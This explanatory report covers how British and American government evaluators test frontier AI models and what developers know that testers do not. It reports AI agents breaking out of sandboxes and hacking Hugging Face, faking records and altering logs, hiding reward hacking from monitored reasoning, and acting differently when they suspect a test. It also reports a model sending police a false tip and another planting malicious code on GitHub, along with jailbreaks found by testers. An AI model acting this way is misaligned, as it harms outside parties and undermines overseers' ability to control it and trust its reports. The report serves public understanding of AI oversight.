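# How government evaluators deal with AI developers who know more than they do

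## Who examines frontier AI models for governments, and on what terms?

Britain and the United States each run a small public office that tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, often before customers or the public can use them (pre-deployment testing). These offices are government evaluators, and the companies that train the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers. The evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user could get round the safeguards against such misuse. They have no general legal right to see a model, so they rely on voluntary access agreements with developers.

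The developer knows a great deal about its model that the evaluators do not, which economists call an information asymmetry. Someone selling a house, for example, knows that the cellar floods in winter, but a buyer who views it in August sees a dry cellar. The buyer can ask about flooding or send a surveyor to look for water marks, but the seller has to answer honestly or let the surveyor into the cellar. Government evaluators are in much the same position, except that a buyer with doubts can walk away, whereas if the evaluators do so, the model goes on sale anyway and they learn nothing about it.

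A government facing a firm that knows more than it does can write general rules and punish breaches. One such rule requires every bank to fund a set share of its lending with its owners' money, and any bank can read it in advance. Governments can also supervise, giving officials continuing access to a firm and discretion over what to examine and what to demand. Bank examiners, for example, read loan files, question managers and may tell a bank to change a practice that no rule forbids. The testing of frontier models looks more like supervision than rule-making, although the European Union and some American states have begun to write rules for developers as well. Evaluators return for model after model and have some choice in what to look for, but they mostly lack the power to make demands of developers.

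### Two institutes and their changing names

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British office in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and called it the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. UK AISI is the usual short form of both names. The institute is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and works by agreement with developers.

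The American office grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has long worked on measurement. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, which were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes later ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation, according to NIST's news listings.

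Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing continued, according to Axios in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, although many had expected it to end when "safety" was dropped from the name. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. It had also renegotiated its first two agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI now worked with the centre under updated memoranda.

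A third name followed within months. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their usage (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By 12 October Reuters was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The order probably prompted the new name, which implies no change in what the centre tests, since "SI" simply replaces "AI".

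CAISSI's staff have several jobs that are in tension. They negotiate the voluntary agreements and lead the government's unclassified evaluations, which focus on what NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also serve as the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation of American technology that the US government considers burdensome. Their budget is $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million.

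### What is public about the agreements

The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI set up access to each company's major new models before and after release, and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The 2026 agreements follow the same outline, and NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, has more detail on how the testing works.

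Developers "frequently" hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed. Publicly sold models refuse many dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what a model could do if a user got past its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use questions and tools that they could not put on a company's ordinary servers. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The government is supposed to learn what the models can do, and developers are supposed to get findings that may lead them to make "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

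None of this requires developers to submit their models, and the announced terms give the centre no power to delay a release or insist on a fix. Coverage depends on which companies sign, and Meta was not among the five that NIST had named by May 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements also left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

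The only public information about the arrangement comes from two press releases, which leave out most of what a reader would need to judge it. They do not specify how many days testers get with a model before release, how close the tested version must be to the one that goes on sale, or whether testers may see training records, internal test results or models that the company uses only in-house. It is also unclear who may publish findings, whether the developer can ask for changes to a report before publication, what either side must do if a test reveals something alarming, and how a party can leave the agreement.

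### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump added a second channel, through the security agencies, by signing Executive Order 14409. He signed it in private, after the White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The signed order gives the government 30 days for its review. The length had been one point of dispute. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, the lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

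Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is the part that concerns frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process, in consultation with the White House and NIST.

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a standing procedure for measuring how capable a model is at advanced cyber operations.
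2. They choose a threshold on that benchmark. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections apply.
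5. Developer and government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The wording of the fourth step is looser than many summaries of the order suggest. It sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum. The period is counted back from the day the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

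In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to the second step because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, as assessors. That would add time to an already short review, but the federation thinks the delay would be manageable because the centres it has in mind already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities.

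The last clause of Section 3 says the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a drug before its maker can sell it. Without such a requirement, a developer can decline at every step. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by a major developer first among the possible gaps in coverage, ahead of a narrow threshold and a review too brief to find the risks.

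But the clause limits only what officials may do under Section 3, not their powers under other laws. Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everybody, as ITPro explains in *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. A report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic called the weakness minor and common to other models. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis, since it allows the Commerce Department to tell a company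 privately that it needs a licence.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, after what Fortune (2026) describes as two weeks of work between the company and the government. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered officials wider early access to its models. *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Enterprise AI World) quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He announced this approval in the same month that the president ruled out preclearance under his order. The testing agreements carry no power to stop a release, but the Commerce Department, which houses the testers, found such a power elsewhere, at least for a model already on the market.

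### The unpublished framework

The order's voluntary framework was due on 1 August 2026. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, that it was complete by the deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Axios then reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three people familiar with the talks, that the White House had no plan to release it and that only participating companies would get the details. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but it does not require the government either to classify the framework or to publish it.

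*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unreleased on 10 September. A month later the Federation of American Scientists was still urging the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which suggests that at least those criteria had not come out by then. It is less certain whether any of the framework has become public since. Outsiders therefore lacked its confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, its rules on intellectual property and insider risk, and its list of partners. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner, and British officials did not respond to its questions.

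On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

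### Why the negotiation does not end

When a developer has a new model nearly ready, staff at the company and in government must agree on which dangers to test for, which version the testers will get, for how long, and with which safeguards off. Once there are results, they must settle how serious each finding is, who else may read it, and whether the developer will change anything before release. The published terms fix almost none of this, so the staff have to work it out themselves, and work most of it out again for the next release. CAISI had done at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if most of them came after the first agreements.

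Few people and companies are involved. Five companies had announced agreements with an office that the Associated Press calls tiny. Some of these companies also had input on the terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before it was final, and White House staff met companies again that week to discuss the finished version. The official who spoke to Axios said that talks on next steps were under way with "many more" firms than those three, so more companies may become involved.

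The people involved change, mostly on the government's side. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days as CAISI's director in the spring of 2026. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A company's negotiators may well remember more about the last round of talks than the official they are dealing with.

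Both sides nonetheless have to consider how their conduct in one evaluation will affect the next. A developer that conceals a problem in one model will bring its next model to the same office, and officials who embarrass a developer over one model will soon be asking it for early access to another, which they have no legal right to demand.

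## What does a developer know that its examiners do not?

Outside evaluators usually examine a frontier model over a remote connection, sending it questions and tasks and studying its responses. They see little of the systems in which the developer builds and uses the model, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out. Most of what they miss falls into six categories: which models the company has, how it trained them, how the version under test differs from the one customers will get, what the company's own staff use models for, what its own tests and incident logs show, and when it plans to release the model. An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involved nearly all six.

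### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Copies of these models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had confined many of them to sealed computing environments with no internet access, but some got out. In July, during a test of hacking ability, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. According to a September letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, roughly 1,200 agents had been coordinating with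 one another, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reports the June alert. Hugging Face gave the dates of the intrusion, which appear in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
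| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI saw such cases in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilt before it resumed testing | Security staff, who did not grasp what the agents had been doing |
| 9–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
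| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI, which notified Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public learned of the May and June warnings |

OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Its staff had seen the early warnings, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been leaving messages for one another, which another team had noticed in late May. If an official had asked those leaders about the messages at the time, they could have given an honest but wrong answer.

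It is less clear when anyone in government found out. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). None of the 16 entries in OpenAI's published timeline records a report to a government, although the timeline mainly lists what the agents did. In its first letter, on 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar was still asking when and how OpenAI had learned of the incident, and in the September letter it complained that key questions remained unanswered.

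### Which models exist, and for what

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the stronger of the two models involved was a "pre-release model". A week later, it said the model was a research prototype for internal use only, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack. This made the incident look less urgent for customers, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim, because it depended on which models the company had and what it planned to do with them. In an August letter, Casar asked whether the reports described two models or two versions of one.

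CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409 are both built around planned releases, so a model that a company means to keep in-house may fall outside them, however capable it is. Even when a company plans to release a model, government testers depend on it to tell them when to start, and release plans change. By late August, for example, OpenAI had postponed the release of its next model, Astra.

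A developer can use a model internally as soon as it exists, often in ways that no customer could. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes company researchers using versions that comply with any request, and systems that can read the company's code or start training runs. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. A regulator hears about products on the market whether or not the developer cooperates, because users complain about them, researchers probe them and rivals compare them, but a model used only internally gets no such attention.

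Outsiders also cannot see how closely a company monitors its own models. Before the incident, OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended this to the evaluations that went wrong. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### A training error at Google

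Google gave a good example of a training fact when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A model that has to write a program, for instance, may pass the tests by printing the expected results without calculating them. Google penalised such shortcuts in training, but in one run it mistakenly applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The model had apparently learned to cheat more often and mention it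 less. The run was small and not part of any model that Google sells, so it illustrates the possible effects of such an error but is not evidence of a fault in Argon.

If a government evaluator had received only the finished model from that run and relied on its reasoning, it would probably have concluded that the model cheated less than it did. An evaluator that also checked the solutions might have caught the shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention, and even measured the 36.4%, but it still would not have known why the reasoning left them out. A model may omit a shortcut because its reasoning is always brief, because it learned from text that skipped such things, or because it suspects that someone is reading. A penalty on the reasoning could produce much the same transcripts.

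Google could tell these explanations apart because it had records of the model's behaviour from the start of training as well as the end. It also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. An outside tester would have needed those records, or would have needed someone at Google to mention the mistake.

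### The tested version and the released one

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. An evaluator testing the bare model and one testing the product could therefore reach opposite conclusions that were both correct. Government testers, who often get models with reduced safeguards, have to rely on the developer to tell them how the two versions differ and what the developer changes after the test.

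Kwon and Casper raise a related difficulty with models used internally, which have no release date by which a version must be final. A company might assess such a model in January and then adjust it daily through February. By March it could be substantially more capable, even though no single change counted as material under the company's own criteria.

### Test results and incident logs

Outsiders often get a developer's own test results late. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in 2025 (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The raw logs rarely leave the company, and they are enormous. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases of a model reaching the open internet (Fortune, 2026). A later search covered 481 million transcripts (The Next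 Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). In one case, a model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

On 9 October Anthropic published another report, on unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. In one automated task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay (81 days by these dates) in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

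The same report covered models that had got into outside servers and reached data that websites charged for. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that its models might have gone after government websites, according to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026). Public bodies were by then among the targets. The Philadelphia police had the evidence in their spam folder for almost three months before Anthropic told them what it was.

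### Can a regulator demand what it does not know about?

Regulators could require developers to hand over the information, but Kwon and Casper think they would face a circular problem. A regulator normally works out whether a law covers an activity, then demands information, and then judges whether the firm has complied. Whether a law on frontier AI applies depends on how much computing power went into a model, what it can do and whether the company has put it to use. A regulator can learn much of this from the market if the product is on sale. If the model is internal, only the company knows, and the regulator cannot compel the company to disclose these facts until it has established that the law applies.

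Their clearest example is a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to provide code, training data and the model itself on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful internal model illegally for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up.

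The argument is persuasive for unknown companies but weaker for frontier developers. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and those that can tend to advertise it, so officials hardly need a register to identify a developer like OpenAI. New York is still creating one under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer will have to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The register will identify the companies but not the models they run internally.

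New York's law and California's SB 53 also require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Officials receive these summaries without first having to prove anything about a particular model. But they don't receive the underlying data, and neither law gives them a way to check what the company wrote. Some duties also depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, and neither law defines the word. Registration and reporting together let officials find the companies, but officials will still know about individual models only what each company decides to put in its summary.

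The Hugging Face incident was a fair test of SB 53, since the law was in force and OpenAI had publicly named itself. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already argued that the law would probably be read this way. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit this, and only if the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". To decide whether an incident meets those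 conditions, officials would often need the details that a report is supposed to give them. This is the same circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, except that here it arises after the developer has been identified.

Arnold and Llerena noted that public accounts in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The late-August reports did. According to Casar's September letter, investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. This bears directly on the condition about deception, but it came out two weeks after the California official had answered. He might have given the same answer anyway, because the condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI and California's has announced an investigation, but both acted only after the company had made the incident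 public.

### What the company has not found out

A subpoena can produce only what a company knows or has on file. OpenAI did hold some things back. For example, it had the outside investigators agree not to examine how well it had handled the incident. Companies can have good reasons for keeping quiet, such as trade secrets or an unfixed software flaw. But OpenAI was also unaware of much that outsiders did not know in July, although the evidence was in its own records. It went back over a training run behind the main model only afterwards, and found that agents had tried more and more often to get round their tasks by probing the systems they ran on, and that the training had rewarded some of them for it.

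The Philadelphia case shows why it matters whether a company withheld a fact or had not looked for it. The 81 days include the time before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip and any time the company then took to tell the police. A long delay in noticing would suggest poor monitoring, while a long delay in reporting would suggest reluctance to admit what happened, and outsiders can easily confuse the two. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, but that alone does not show whether it knew. An examiner who asks only whether there have been any incidents will hear only about those that staff have noticed. It would be better to ask the company to search its transcripts for unauthorised internet access and explain how it searched.

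Some facts are known to neither the developer nor its examiners. After an incident in its own tests in July, UK AISI could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). Anthropic faced a similar puzzle when its models attacked real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. This false description may have contributed to the attacks, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

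Sometimes a fact about a model stays unknown because no one has invented a test for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which would make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist. A disclosure law would not have revealed it, since Google had probably never measured it either.

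### What the government knows

Officials also withhold information from developers. The benchmark and threshold under Executive Order 14409 are secret, so a developer cannot tell from its own tests whether the order covers its model. This secrecy is defensible, because a company that knew the threshold could train a model to fall just short of it. It is harder to justify withholding the rest of the framework from the companies that have to follow it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the few companies the White House had consulted were "essentially relying on memory" for what it contained.

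*White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and to send the results through internal government channels. Under the agreements, a developer should still receive findings about its own model. But CAISI can compare models from at least five companies, and no developer can make that comparison with its rivals' unreleased models.

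The government's most valuable information is probably intelligence about who might misuse a model. Suppose a developer finds its model can help with one awkward step in making a pathogen, and rates this as a minor risk because the other steps are harder. An official who knows of a group that has managed all the other steps would rate the risk much higher, but may not be free to explain why. Classified meetings are one way to share such information. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the staff of a House committee in a classified session, which also touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" activity against American AI (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)). However, only people with security clearances can attend such meetings, and they cannot tell most of their colleagues what they heard.

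## What have government tests of frontier models found, and what followed?

Government evaluators learn about a model from what its developer chooses to tell them and, beyond that, mainly by running it. They have run tests dozens of times since 2024, but the public record is patchy. It is most complete for the earliest tests and for a British test in July 2026 that went badly wrong.

### One test from start to finish

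The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model that the British and American institutes tested jointly before release. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the American institute announced its access agreement, and the institute probably had the finished model for much less time than that. Evaluators can get more time by testing an early version, but that version may change before release.

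Once evaluators have a version of the model, they try to get the best performance out of it, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written at about the time of the Sonnet test, describes the usual methods. Testers reword their prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, look for ways past its safeguards, and add software that lets it use tools or retry after an error. They keep the tasks they practise on separate from the ones they score, to avoid overestimating the model's abilities.

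The tests range from cheap to very expensive. In the cheapest, a computer puts hundreds of questions to the model and another model grades the answers. Evaluators also set the model long tasks, often "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to find a piece of data hidden in a computer system. Experts may then spend days probing it by hand. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former adviser to the American institute, describes this probing as a broad search for weaknesses followed by targeted attacks on any that turn up. The most expensive tests compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

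UK AISI arranged these methods in tiers, so that a worrying result in a quick test would lead to a slower one. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. Tests with some manual work took another week or two, and the most thorough took several weeks.

The two institutes separately tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biological knowledge, its hacking and software development abilities, and its safeguards. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked on the version it tested. Evaluators normally take such findings to the developer, which may dispute them, fix something or release the model as it is. The institutes published their joint report on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

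They did the same for OpenAI's o1 that December. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The report came out about two weeks after the model's release. Neither report described any change to the model as a result of the testing, and both warned that the testers had limited time and resources.

### What each kind of access reveals

Evaluators with only query access to the version of a model that customers will get can test its safeguards well. If a dangerous request succeeds, the safeguards have a hole. A failed request is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may be refusing, or may need a better prompt. Testers may also be unable to send enough queries. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, outside researchers often share a single connection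 with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards removes most of the doubt about refusals. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out a further advantage when the worry is human misuse. If evaluators are allowed to retrain an unguarded model and still cannot get dangerous help from it, a criminal using the guarded product probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart think this reasoning fails for harm that a model might cause by itself, because evaluators would have to find the limit of what the model can do, and the model might deliberately underperform. Testing an unguarded version also doesn't show how well the safeguards work, so a full assessment needs both versions.

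Some developers also let evaluators read the model's complete written reasoning, while customers usually see at most a summary. UK AISI had this access for the OpenAI and Anthropic models it compared in October 2026, and relied on it heavily.

The fullest access is to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. An evaluator who has them can retrain the model freely, run as many tests as their computers allow, and study the model's internal activity. Studying internal activity matters most when the model's words may be misleading. For example, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which can't be done through a query interface. In some cases the model then behaved worse.

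Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that even an evaluator with full control over a test's design cannot rigorously examine many safety properties through queries alone. The published agreements do not guarantee the American testers access to model weights. But the testers can download the weights of many Chinese models, as CAISI did to evaluate DeepSeek's in 2025. CAISI may therefore have had fuller access to DeepSeek's models than to those of its American partners.

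### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest evidence that government testing changed a product comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025 about their work with the two institutes. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the agent could have taken over its session and acted as the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

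Meanwhile, UK AISI was attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI said some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how it enforced its rules or trained its filters. Government testers also found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's safeguards, a method that gets past them for almost any forbidden request. Anthropic said it changed the design of its safeguards because blocking that one method would have left similar ones open.

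These accounts come from the companies, but some of their claims are specific enough to count as evidence. CAISI knew when it had reported the flaws, so it could have contradicted OpenAI's claim to have fixed them in one day. No outsider could disprove a company's general claim that government feedback made its models safer.

All the repairs were to security or safeguards. Engineers can fix a vulnerability in a product and check that the attack no longer works, but they cannot do the same for a model that has become too good at hacking. The developer has to delay such a model, restrict who gets it or add safeguards, and each of these is a bigger burden than a day's work.

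### Forty evaluations and few results

When NIST announced in May 2026 the total number of tests CAISI had run, it did not list the models, dates or findings. A month later, the White House halted the centre's public reports on advanced models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the tests came before a model's release, or whether any test delayed a release. Knight said in June 2025 that, to her knowledge, testing in general had not yet found extreme chemical, biological or nuclear risks, but today's models are far more capable than those she was discussing.

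UK AISI has published more, including an April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

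A month later UK AISI tested a newer version. It finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

With only ten attempts, however, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail all ten attempts in about one series out of eighteen, so ten failures do not rule out a useful attack. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. Even so, the "Cooling Tower" result suggests that a capability assessment can go out of date within a month, even when the model's name stays the same.

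| Test | Access | Known gaps | Time | Change on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | Versions supplied before release | Time for fuller elicitation | Under eight weeks for the Americans on Sonnet | None |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | An early look, then the released product | Not public | Within July | Two flaws fixed in one business day |
| Misuse safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Prototype safeguards and versions without them | Not public | Months | Fixes at OpenAI, a redesign at Anthropic |
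| CAISI's 40 or more evaluations | Often versions with reduced safeguards | Not public | Not public | None public |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026 | Two versions about a month apart | Not public | Not public | None public |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its restriction to selected organisations at the same time, so UK AISI's published results cannot have prompted the restriction. Private findings might have contributed.

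### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model practises attacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that staff had left the internet connected so that the models could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, they had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

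In the worst run, the evaluators told Mythos 5 to break into a small test network, but their instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. After trying permitted methods and failing, the model found that one of the test machines contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code in a GitHub project belonging to developers who had nothing to do with the test, so that the machine would download it. This is known as a supply-chain attack.

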